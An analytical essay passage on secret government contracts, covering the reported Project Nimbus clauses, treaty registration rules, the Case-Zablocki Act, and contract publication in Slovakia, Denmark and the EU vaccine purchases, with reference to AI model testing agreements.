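For years Google defended Nimbus by saying that Israeli ministries had agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, which forbid customers to violate people's legal rights or cause serious harm. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) pointed out that a 63-page overview of the contract, published on Israel's procurement website, contradicted Google. According to the overview, Israel had adjusted the companies' terms, and the adjusted version contained "the only terms that shall apply". The Finance Ministry refused to release that version because it was confidential. Partial publication therefore cast serious doubt on Google's claim but did not show which rules Israel had to follow.

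Google also said that Nimbus was "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This may be literally true. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal Google reports that put classified work under a separate contract called Natrolite. But few people hearing Google's statement would have guessed that, according to the same reports, the company expected Nimbus to handle unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

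The reports also warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with its software. A team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive information that they could not share with the rest of the company. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google went ahead without that restriction.

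### What the leaked documents reportedly show

On October 29, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to +972, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted to keep foreign courts, or pressure from employees and shareholders, from cutting off the service.

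Ganz had already disclosed the general rule in 2021, so the main news was the penalties and that the rule held even when Israel was at fault. The second point is hard to reconcile with the files seen by The New York Times, which recorded that Israel had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its rules, and only the full text could settle the question. Perhaps Israel withdrew that concession, or the right applies only to breaches of the adjusted terms. One of Google's internal reports suggests another answer, that Israel would win any conflict between the two sets of rules because they would be read "in the way which is the most advantageous to the customer".

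The other, stranger demand concerned secret orders for customer data. A court or law enforcement agency can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. American agencies can do this to American companies even when the data is stored abroad. The companies also planned to host Israel's data in Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany until the data centres in Israel were ready, which probably made European orders a more pressing risk.

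The contract reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel anyway, by sending it a small payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount is the foreign country's telephone code, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An order from the US, whose code is 1, would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels (about $300), and one from Ireland, whose code is 353, to a payment of 3,530 shekels. Canada shares the US code, so a payment of 1,000 shekels could refer to either country. If a company concluded that it could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, so Israel would still learn that some government had secretly obtained its data.

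Former US prosecutors and other lawyers told the Guardian that the payments could violate a company's duty to keep an order secret. Others thought the payments were a clever device that might comply with the letter of the law. According to the documents, Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, which would leave the companies to choose between breaking the contract and breaking their legal obligations.

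### The denials

Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. AWS said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". The Finance Ministry called the claim that its suppliers were breaking the law "false, irresponsible, and baseless", according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*.

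These are firm denials of illegality, but not of the clause's existence. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company answered when asked whether it had ever made such a payment. The ministry said it would not "legitimize the article's claims by disclosing private commercial terms". The companies may have agreed to the clause without ever intending to use it, or no order may ever have triggered it. The journalists may also have misread it, although they had what they described as the final contract and interviewed people familiar with the negotiations.

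Confidentiality may have hurt Google and Amazon. AWS said it does not discuss its relationship with a customer without the customer's consent. If the contract does not contain the reported clause, the companies have a strong interest in publishing it but may not be free to.

### Why a coded payment is not a trade secret

The payment code is useful only while foreign courts and prosecutors, whose orders it is designed to get around, don't know about it. A judge who knew what 1,000 shekels meant could forbid the company to pay it. A secret formula, by contrast, still works after rivals learn it, and a company guards it because it will lose money if they copy it.

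A term isn't improper just because it depends on secrecy. A contract to repair a weakness in a radar system also has to stay secret, at least until the radar is fixed. But an enemy has no right to know about the weakness, whereas a court that orders a company to stay silent has legal authority over that company and relies on it to obey. So it matters who the information is hidden from and whether they are entitled to it.

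Israel's aim was more reasonable than its method. If a ministry keeps its files on its own servers, a foreign prosecutor generally has to ask the ministry for them. Once the files are in an American company's cloud, the prosecutor can go to the company instead, and the ministry may never find out, which any government would dislike. But Israel could have protected itself in ways that would still have worked if the contract were published. It could have kept its most sensitive files off the cloud, and the Finance Ministry said in 2021 that some data would stay off it. It could have encrypted files with keys that the companies did not hold, although this is harder for data that their AI tools have to analyse. Or it could have asked the companies to notify it whenever the law allowed.

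### Who else the secret terms affect

The reported Nimbus terms affect people who had no part in the deal and, in some cases, no way to protect themselves. Most confidential terms harm somebody slightly, but customers who miss out on a secret discount, for example, can still negotiate for themselves.

| Reported term | What Israel gains | Who else it affects | Whether it would work if published |
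|---|---|---|---|
| Coded payments | Warning of secret orders | Foreign courts, and victims whose cases depend on a confidential investigation | No |
| Duty to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign requests for data | Time, and a company that must fight on its behalf | Foreign investigators | Mostly, since courts are used to companies appealing |
| Ban on suspending the service | Protection from boycotts | Palestinians whom the military might monitor with the tools | Yes, and Israel announced a version of it |
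| Adjusted terms of service | Wider freedom to use the products | Employees and investors who relied on Google's usual terms | Yes, but Google would have had to stop citing its usual terms |

The contract's ban on suspending service would harm a Palestinian under surveillance just as much if it were public. Secrecy did a different harm by letting Google reassure people who might otherwise have objected. In October 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees that everything on its public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy. More than three years earlier, an internal report had warned that the contract might prevent Google from acting on abuses.

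### What outsiders could do before and after the leak

Employees had objected from the beginning, and in May 2021 more than 250 signed a letter asking Google to end contracts with institutions that supported violations of Palestinian rights, including the army. After sit-ins at two offices in April 2024, the police arrested nine protesters and Google fired about 50 people. Before the leak, employees who wanted a compromise could ask the company to enforce its own policies. Afterwards this looked futile, and the obvious demand was for Google to leave the contract. The leak gave the employees a better argument but no more power, since Google had warned internally that Israel could extend the deal with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

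Microsoft, by contrast, cut off some of the Israeli military's services in September 2025 in response to reports by the same three outlets that the military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud. According to Globes, Microsoft was free to do so because it had supplied the services under a standard commercial contract. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

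A second leak showed that the same result may be hard to get from Amazon. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. AWS replied that it could not see what its customers were doing. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* noted that the documents did not establish whether the software had led to any particular arrest. If the military bought the service through Nimbus, Amazon could not follow Microsoft's example without risking the penalties.

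Shareholders knew less about the contract before the leaks. In 2025 some proposed an independent audit of how Google's parent company, Alphabet, checks whether customers use its products to harm human rights. The board recommended voting against it, citing its existing oversight. Shareholders can now ask more specific questions, such as how large the penalties are and whether Google has ever sent a coded payment. A conflict between a contract and a court order is also a financial risk, which may interest investors who do not care about the politics.

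Foreign courts gained the most from the leaks, because they can protect themselves without anyone having to win a case. An American judge can now write a secrecy order that expressly forbids any payment or signal to the customer. Prosecutors can ask the companies under oath whether they have sent either, and could look for payments of exactly 1,000 or 3,530 shekels. The companies and Israel could agree on a new code, but courts would be more suspicious of it.

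No court or regulator seems to have opened a public case over the payments by early December 2026, though an investigation of this kind might be secret. The European Union could apply pressure indirectly, because it recognises Israel's data protection as adequate, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data there freely. Critics had called for a review before the leak, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy*. *Answer given by Mr McGrath on behalf of the European Commission* explains that the Commission follows media reports and can propose suspending an adequacy decision. But a suspension would punish Israeli businesses generally and would not remove the clause.

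In 2026 most of the visible reaction came from individuals. Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reported in June that students had walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned on October 20 after trying for a year to get colleagues to discuss Nimbus. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori had agreed never to disparage the company, but Google told its UK staff in early November that it would not enforce that clause against former employees.

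The leak did not cause all of this. Liguori objected to Nimbus before October 2025 and decided to leave when Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. Google's concession also covers criticism, not the publication of a confidential contract.

### Leaks as a route to disclosure

FOIA was little help with Nimbus because the customer was a foreign government. The coded payments would probably still be secret without a leak, but the leak came nearly four and a half years after the contract was signed. The public learned only what the journalists chose to report, and no judge made Israel answer the journalists, although a judge had made the Pentagon answer Anthropic.

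Leaks can't be relied on to reveal the worst terms of an agreement. They depend on someone with access taking a serious personal risk, and that person may care about one clause and overlook another. The internal Google files and the Finance Ministry papers came out at different times and gave different impressions of whether Google could suspend a customer.

A law requiring full publication might not have revealed the clause. Israel could have claimed a security exemption, or put the clause in a side letter or an unwritten understanding, as governments have done with secret treaties. But a side letter that broke a publication law would be riskier to sign, and a company might refuse to honour an understanding that it could not enforce or explain to its auditors. The law would have had most of its effect before the signing, when Google's and Amazon's lawyers had to decide whether they could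 defend the clause in front of an American judge.

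## What treaty publication rules achieved

Since 1920, international rules have required governments to publish the agreements they make with each other. The history of these rules is the longest available test of whether a legal duty to publish changes what parties sign, and it includes one attempt to deny secret agreements any legal force.

### From open covenants to the UN Charter

Before the First World War, European governments regularly made secret alliances, and during the war they made secret promises of territory. The Bolsheviks embarrassed Britain and France in 1917 by publishing several of these secret agreements from the Russian archives. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among the Fourteen Points, the terms on which the United States proposed to end the war.

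The idea became Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect in January 1920. Members had to register every new treaty with the League's Secretariat, which had to publish it as soon as possible. The article ended, "No such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered." Wilson wrote that provision, according to *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017), a history based partly on foreign ministry archives. Two other Americans, David Hunter Miller and Robert Lansing, had introduced the requirements to publish and register.

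The penalty looked well designed, because a secret alliance is useful only if the allies can rely on each other, but lawyers soon doubted that unregistered treaties were really non-binding. In 1921 a committee appointed by the League concluded that a treaty exists as soon as the parties consent to it, that neither can then withdraw on its own, and that failing to register it only suspends the duty to carry it out. The committee proposed a milder rule, under which nobody could invoke an unregistered treaty before the League's bodies or its court. The Manchester Guardian headlined its report on the proposal "A Threat to the League", and the League never amended the registration article.

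In 1945, the founders of the United Nations chose a milder rule than that of the League of Nations, under which treaties were not binding until registered. Article 102 of the UN Charter still requires members to register every treaty, but the penalty for not doing so is that a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN organ.

Suppose one country secretly promises to defend another and then refuses. Read literally, Article 18 would leave the ally with no legal claim. Under Article 102 the promise is binding and the refusal breaks it, but the ally cannot rely on the treaty at the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Azaria explains in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* that secrecy does not affect an agreement's legal force, and the ally may still be able to bring a claim in a court outside the UN system or retaliate.

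The modern penalty does little to deter deliberate secrecy, because two governments that want to hide a treaty are unlikely to want to argue about it at the United Nations. If they later disagree, one of them can register it late. Qatar did this in 1991, shortly before suing Bahrain, and the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that late registration did not make an agreement any less binding.

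### How well registration worked

The system has succeeded as a public library of treaties. *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice*, a 1934 comment in the American Journal of International Law, reported that the League had published 144 volumes containing 3,223 instruments. It found relatively few cases in which a government had clearly failed to register something it should have. The United Nations recorded more than 20,000 treaties and related actions, such as ratifications, between 1989 and 1994. But these totals don't show how many agreements governments withheld.

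Governments began looking for ways around Article 18 almost immediately. In September 1920 France and Belgium made a secret military accord. They registered an exchange of letters approving it, but not the accord itself. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, concluded that officials would have to "rely on the pledged word of France and Belgium" that the accord, which they had not seen, was consistent with the Covenant. Readers of the League's treaty series could learn the accord's date and parties, but not its terms.

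The British Treasury also worried about having to register financial arrangements with other governments, some of which, it noted, were "not even published to our own Parliament". Donaldson uses this history to challenge the assumption that treaty-making has become steadily more open, and describes how secret treaties survived even in liberal democracies.

The rule that unregistered treaties were not binding seems to have had little effect in court. The 1934 comment found only two disputes in which anyone had relied on it. In the first, Mexico argued in July 1928 that a claims convention with France was not binding because France had not shown that it was registered. France registered the convention on August 4, possibly in response. The commission's president rejected Mexico's argument, mainly because Mexico did not then belong to the League. The League's own court never refused to apply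 a treaty because it was unregistered, and in 1924 it relied on a protocol six days before anyone registered it.

The second dispute shows how such a penalty can give a government an excuse to disown obligations it dislikes. In 1923 five Central American countries agreed not to recognise governments that took power by force. General Maximiliano Martínez took power that way in El Salvador in 1931, and in 1933 the country's National Assembly declared the treaty non-existent because nobody had registered it, although its text had been in print for ten years.

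The same thing could happen with AI agreements. If a testing agreement had no force until CAISI published it, a developer that no longer wanted to hand over its models could benefit from an official's failure to post it. Withholding legal force from unpublished contracts works better when the party that wants the contract enforced can also get it published. A supplier waiting to be paid has a strong reason to get its contract published, which may help explain why Slovakia could adopt a similar rule for government purchases.

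### The Case-Zablocki Act

US presidents make many international agreements without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began uncovering military aid and base agreements that Congress had known nothing about. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then gave the State Department 60 days after any non-treaty agreement took effect to send Congress its text. Separate rules required the department to publish agreements but let it omit those it considered of too little public interest.

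For decades nobody outside the government could tell how well this worked. To find out, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued under FOIA for *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020). They obtained 5,689 of the cover memos that the State Department had attached to unclassified agreements it sent to Congress between 1989 and 2017, and compared them with three databases of published agreements.

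The State Department's main public database contained only 31% of the agreements. A commercial database contained 83%, largely because a law librarian, Igor Kavass, had persuaded the department to send him copies and had searched the National Archives for others. State Department lawyers told the researchers they considered the commercial database more reliable than their own. The memos also revealed nearly 300 unclassified agreements whose existence had apparently never been public.

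Reporting to Congress was poor as well. The commercial database held 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. The researchers read a random sample of 92 and judged that the department might have had a good reason not to report perhaps half of them, for example because they were Senate-approved treaties, non-binding or trivial. Including the gaps in the other databases, that left well over a thousand agreements that the department apparently should have reported. Some were important, including one that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan.

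The researchers could not always tell whether the State Department had failed to report an agreement or had reported it and lost the memo. They later learned that the Afghan one had been "misfiled". They found more disorganization than deliberate concealment. Other agencies did not always tell the department what they had signed, and the congressional staff who received the reports said they had no time to read them carefully.

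The department had already shown that it could publish a larger share of its agreements. Between 2006 and 2013 it used a website to publish about 88% of the agreements it reported, but it then stopped updating the site.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. Congress also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to check the results every three years. The first audit is GAO's *International Commitments* (2026).

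| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements covered | Binding ones only | Also non-binding ones likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy |
| Report to Congress | Within 60 days of taking effect | In the month after signing, and again after taking effect |
| Publication deadline | 180 days after taking effect | 120 days after taking effect |
| Reported late | About 40% (2006–2013) | 29% (October 2023–March 2025) |
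| Published by the State Department | 31% of reported agreements in its main database (1989–2017) | An estimated 86% of those it had to publish |

The last row makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the older figure includes agreements that the department was allowed to leave out. The department also met the new publication deadline only about half the time, and it put the texts on four web pages with no way to search them together.

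GAO estimated that the State Department published all of the non-binding documents it had to, but only 77% of the binding agreements. So a government can publish informal memoranda routinely once the law requires it. But the auditors could count only what agencies had handed over. The State Department does not ask agencies to confirm that they have nothing else to report, and it has not given staff a clear way to report violations.

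The reform also exempted a very large group of documents, the non-binding instruments made under military or intelligence powers. The Pentagon identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to another lawsuit by the same three scholars, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (2026). Under State Department regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an agency's breach of the rules does not affect its agreement's validity.

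### Whether these rules reach deals with companies

Article 102 of the UN Charter does not cover agreements with companies. In 1952 the International Court of Justice considered Iran's oil concession to a British company. Britain argued that the concession was also a kind of treaty, because Iran had granted it after the two governments settled a dispute through the League of Nations. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. By that reasoning, no one has to register the British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind or Israel's Nimbus contract.

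The Case-Zablocki Act comes slightly closer to covering agreements with AI developers. It applies to non-binding instruments with foreign governments, international organisations or "foreign entities, including non-state actors". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are American, so their agreements with CAISI fall outside it. But if CAISI signed a memorandum with a Canadian developer such as Cohere, and the memorandum was likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, the State Department might have to publish it within 120 days. This makes sense because Congress was trying to keep track of foreign policy, but American law could therefore require more openness about a small foreign developer's agreement than about OpenAI's.

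The act may matter more for agreements between governments on AI testing. If the American and British governments wrote down the terms on which AISI regained access to American models in autumn 2026, the State Department might have to publish them by early 2027, unless officials made the deal under intelligence powers. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether such a document exists.

Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety in 2026, under which their institutes will share information about risks and do joint research on testing. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists those aims but does not reproduce the signed text. If the memorandum is non-binding, as such documents usually are, Article 102 of the UN Charter does not require either country to register it.

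### The missiles in Turkey

The best-known argument for secret agreements comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months. He said the Soviet Union could not publicly mention this as part of a deal. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. When Khrushchev sent a letter recording the promise about Turkey, Robert Kennedy gave it back. The American missiles were gone by the end of April 1963.

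Publishing the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey might have undermined it. Turkey was an ally and had not agreed to give up the missiles, and other NATO members might have concluded that Washington would trade away their defences under pressure. President Kennedy would also have faced fierce criticism at home. Secrecy may therefore have helped to prevent a nuclear war, which is a far better reason for it than a company's wish to avoid bad publicity.

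The secrecy had costs, however. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress in 1963 that there had been no deal. For more than two decades many Americans believed that Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise, a dangerous lesson for later presidents. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, did not admit until 1989 that he had cut its explicit account of the promise. The reasons for secrecy were strong in October 1962 and much weaker once the missiles had gone.

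The promise was also unusually easy to verify, because the Soviet Union, the only party that needed to check it, could see whether the missiles left Turkey. By contrast, the people a testing agreement is supposed to protect cannot see whether CAISI received a model.

The missile promise was one of many secret agreements. Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, estimated that the United States is probably party to between 1,000 and 1,800 of them. She argued that they should not automatically arouse suspicion, since most of those that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter and some advance its purposes. For example, the United States and Russia agreed in July 2017 to keep Iranian-backed fighters out of certain areas of Syria.

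One reply is that the agreements we know about may not be typical. Leakers are more likely to expose scandalous agreements, which would make those still secret better than the known ones. But governments also tend to declassify the agreements they are proud of, which would make those still secret worse. A second reply is that an agreement can be legal under the Charter and still be one that voters would reject, as some might have rejected the missile promise.

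Deeks accepted that secrecy creates problems for democracy and proposed procedures to reduce them. These procedures depend on officials who know the secret and are willing to object. The record of the Case-Zablocki Act is not encouraging, because congressional staff lacked time to study even the unclassified agreements they received.

Her argument also applies less well to companies. Governments sometimes need secrecy to stop fighting each other, and no court can reliably make them keep their promises. A developer with a Pentagon supply contract can sue if it is not paid. The closest AI equivalent to the missile promise is probably an understanding between governments, such as the one that restored Britain's access to American models.

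### Negotiating in public and in private

Wilson's phrase called for agreements to be public and for governments to negotiate them in public. He dropped the second demand within months, explaining that he had never meant to rule out private discussions of delicate matters, only secret agreements. The political scientist David Stasavage later used game theory to show why the two demands have different effects.

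Stasavage (2004), *Open-door or closed-door?*, models representatives who bargain for people who cannot be sure whether their representative shares their interests, and who know less than the representative about how much the other side would concede. The representative cares about both the outcome and looking loyal.

Suppose an official is negotiating how many days before release CAISI will get each new model. The public would like 60 days. The official has learned that the developer will accept 30 but walk away if asked for more. The public doesn't know this, and some people suspect the official wants a job at the company.

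If the talks are public, an honest official who proposes 30 days of access looks the same as one who is doing the company a favour. The simplest way to appear loyal is to demand 60 days, but then the developer walks away and the public gets no access at all. An official who does favour the company may also demand 60 for show, so the public can't necessarily tell whom to trust by watching the talks. Public talks do at least make it harder for that official to propose ten days.

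In private talks, an honest official can settle for 30 without anyone seeing who gave way, but a dishonest one can settle for ten and claim the company would accept no more. Private talks are therefore better when people mostly trust their negotiators and a breakdown would do serious harm. People who have good reason to suspect their negotiators and could live without a deal are better off with public talks.

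*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, reaches a similar result when the public doubts a negotiator's skill rather than their loyalty. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in public to look as though they have judged the other side correctly.

In Agranov and Tergiman's experiment, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, participants who had to compete for a share used private messages to make deals with whoever was in power. When all messages had to be public, they competed less and the outcomes were more equal. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private talks make settlement easier but also let the disputing governments make deals at other countries' expense.

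But even the theories that favour private talks assume that the public sees the result. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* uses "closed-door" to describe bargaining in which people observe only the final outcome. CAISI's agreements are more secret, because the public cannot see whether the official got 30 days or ten. These theories therefore offer a reason to keep drafts and offers private, but not to withhold the signed text.

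Publishing the final terms would also reduce the main weakness of private talks. If one developer's agreement gave CAISI ten days and four others gave it 30, people would ask why, and the official would have to explain. But publication would mainly show what an agreement requires, as the text of the September accord did. *The Transparency Tax* (2018) distinguishes this kind of openness from openness about the reasons for a law and the people behind it.

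Keeping the talks private is not enough when a party cannot be seen to make the concession. President Kennedy could not have signed a public agreement to remove the missiles from Turkey, however discreetly his brother had negotiated it. An AI developer that fears setting a precedent for its other customers has a similar problem, as did the Pentagon in 2026 once it had publicly insisted on "all lawful uses". Delaying publication would help only if the reason for secrecy faded with time. Kennedy's reason had largely faded by the time the missiles left Turkey, but the developer may be just as worried a year later.

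## What happened when governments published their purchase contracts

Since January 2011, most public contracts in Slovakia, including those for government purchases, have taken effect only after being published online. The League of Nations had tried to deny legal force to unpublished treaties in much the same way, but largely failed.

### Slovakia's contract register

The law was meant to reduce corruption in procurement, which Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues describe as a long-standing problem in *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia* (2016). It covers contracts that spend Slovak or EU public money or dispose of public property, according to *Publication Duty Endangering The Validity Of Contracts* (2012) by the law firm Schoenherr. Ministries and other central bodies must use a central register, while other authorities can use their own websites or the state's Commercial Bulletin.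 Schoenherr warned that the duty had caused practical difficulties, since a contract has no effect without proper publication. Slovak law reduces this danger by letting a supplier send the contract to the Bulletin if the authority delays. An official who regrets a deal therefore can't escape it by leaving it off the website, as El Salvador did when it disowned an unregistered treaty.

Officials must publish contracts of any value but may withhold personal data and business strategies, according to the Open Society Foundations, a charity network that supports transparency campaigns. Almost half of the published contracts have only nominal value, because they are amendments, framework agreements or barter deals. A rule that applied only to contracts worth at least, say, €100,000 could miss many of these, including amendments that change the meaning of a much larger contract.

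People use Slovakia's contract register. Central authorities published more than 780,000 contracts between 2011 and 2014, and municipalities over a million more, according to the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). The central database received about 54,000 visits a month. Mainstream media ran 25% more stories about procurement than before. A review by the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, cites a newspaper report on hospitals that paid up to twice the normal price for contrast agents used in medical scans. Interviews for the Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study* (2013) suggested that the data had also helped watchdog groups expand.

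The evidence on competition comes mainly from a 2015 study by the Slovak branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. The share of Slovak tenders with a single bidder fell from over half to less than a third. The average number of bidders more than doubled between 2011 and 2014, according to *Slovak Contract Register*, a summary by the Czech campaign group Rekonstrukce státu, which wanted a similar law. Slovakia rose to 54th place in Transparency International's corruption ranking, its best result since 2008.

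The law may have caused some of this. A firm that can read the previous contract can see the price and the work required, which helps it decide whether to bid. But the study compares Slovakia before and after the law, not with a similar country that had no such law. Firms that were short of private work after the financial crisis may have turned to the government anyway. The corruption ranking measures perceptions, and a country can rise in it because others fall. Gabriel Šípoš, who co-wrote the study, had belonged to the Center for Global Development group that recommended publishing contracts.

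The figures are more convincing as evidence against Sanchez-Graells's warning that firms might avoid public tenders to protect their secrets, since the number of bidders in Slovakia went up. The increase doesn't mean the market became open to everyone. In a profile of Slovak procurement, the European Commission found that smaller firms won 25% of contracts, below the EU average of 29%. The increase also doesn't show whether the government paid less, because members of a cartel can all submit bids after agreeing who will win.

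### Danish concrete

In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave individual customers secret discounts, typically more than a quarter off. The Council expected that builders who could see the discounts would shop around and push prices down. It collected invoice prices from 18 plants for two common grades of concrete. Roughly every three months, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

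Instead, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reported that the average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% in less than a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The rise was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark's second largest city, where four plants supplied nearly the whole market. The Council released its first figures in April 1994, and by July prices there had risen by 20–25%. Early in the year, individual plants' prices had differed from the local average by up to 30%. By 1995 they differed by only 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

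Suppose two plants both charge 500 kroner, and one secretly offers a builder 400 to win an order. If the rival can't see the discount, it notices only that it has lost some business, which could have many causes. The first plant keeps the extra order and goes on charging everyone else 500. Both plants are tempted to do this, so prices drift down. Once the Council publishes invoice prices, the rival sees the discount within a few months and matches it. The first plant has then gained one order but lost income on all the others, so it is better off never offering the discount, even if the two plants never meet or agree on anything.

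The three economists also considered other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. In the working paper version, they added that the prices of various grades the Council did not publish rose only in line with general prices. This is probably their best evidence, because a building boom should have raised those prices too. They had no figures from before 1994 or from regions without publication, so they could not rule out every other cause. The Council apparently accepted that the policy had failed, and it stopped publishing in December 1996.

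The Danish figures were useful to sellers because they were reliable and recent. They were reliable because they came from invoices. A trade association could not easily have collected such reliable figures, since a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them. The figures came out only about three months late, which was evidently too soon to protect buyers.

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, note that economists have found open information helps buyers choose well in some cases and helps sellers collude in others. The concrete market was close to the worst case for collusion, because concrete is the same whoever makes it and new firms rarely entered the market. Lorries can carry it only about 20 miles, so each builder had few possible suppliers.

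The market for advanced AI shares some of these conditions. Only a few companies build the strongest models, and they repeatedly compete for the same government customers. But their products differ and change every few months, so a competitor that sees a low price can't easily tell whether it reflects a discount or a weaker model. Publishing prices would probably do little to help companies coordinate them for the Pentagon's prototypes, since each contract is for different work. The risk is greater for chatbot subscriptions, which agencies buy per user and can compare fairly easily. Companies publish list prices for many of these subscriptions and negotiate discounts in private, as the Danish concrete firms did.

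### The EU's vaccine contracts

In 2020 and 2021 the European Commission ordered more than a billion doses of Covid vaccine on behalf of EU countries. It paid about €2.7 billion in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (2024). The Commission kept the prices secret, but on December 17, 2020, after opposition politicians had accused Belgium's government of setting aside too little money for vaccines, its budget secretary, Eva De Bleeker, published a table of them on Twitter. AstraZeneca's vaccine was the cheapest at €1.78 a dose, and Moderna's was the most expensive at $18. According to Meyer's *Here's how much Europe will pay for each COVID-19 vaccine* (2020), the tweet was a mistake by her communications team. "It seems we were a bit too transparent," a spokesman told The National.

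The Commission would not comment on the leaked vaccine prices and stressed its confidentiality clauses, according to Malay Mail's *European Commission embarrassed by vaccine price leak* (2020). Its chief spokesman, Eric Mamer, argued that the companies would not have signed without secrecy over prices. That may be true of the first contracts, but Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna sold the EU more vaccine in 2021, after the leak. This is only weak evidence that disclosing prices does not harm bargaining, because the companies may have charged more as a result of the leak, and an order of that size is hard to turn down.

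A month later AstraZeneca announced it would deliver much less by March than planned because of production problems in Belgium. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the contract required only its best efforts, while the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it contained "binding orders", according to BBC's *Covid*. Outsiders could not tell who was right. The legal commentator David Allen Green had tried to work out the terms partly from a different supplier's contract. On January 29, 2021, with AstraZeneca's agreement, the Commission published a redacted copy, hoping it would support the EU's case.

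Both the EU and AstraZeneca could cite the published contract in their favour. It used the phrase "best reasonable efforts", which helped AstraZeneca, but it also listed Britain among the places where the company should try to make vaccine for the EU, as Blenkinsop reported for Reuters. The Commission had denied that the contract reserved British production for Britain. Its spokesman, Mamer, also insisted that AstraZeneca had accepted a firm delivery schedule, according to AFP's *EU publishes redacted AstraZeneca vaccine contract* (2021). Publication didn't end the dispute, which went to a Belgian court that spring, but it let people debate the actual clauses instead of guessing at them. *What the AstraZeneca agreement actually says* (Green, 2021), for example, interprets the published text.

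The Commission also botched the redaction. An ordinary PDF reader could display some of the hidden text, and Der Spiegel used one to find that the EU had agreed to pay €870 million for 300 million doses, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2021). EUobserver's *EU admits redaction error in AstraZeneca contract* reports that the Commission admitted its mistake a few days later. The hidden figures work out at €2.90 a dose, compared with €1.78 in De Bleeker's table. The table may have left out money the EU had paid in advance. If so, anyone who used the leaked price to judge whether another country had overpaid would have made a bad comparison without knowing the payment terms.

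### What the court allowed the Commission to withhold

Several members of the European Parliament had asked for the contracts in January 2021. They received redacted copies that June and less heavily redacted ones in February 2022, and sued for the rest. The EU's General Court ordered the Commission to give the judges the complete contracts to read. In its *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), the court considered, for each kind of clause, whether the Commission had shown a foreseeable risk to the companies' commercial interests, and reached different answers for different clauses.

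| Clause | Could the Commission withhold it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
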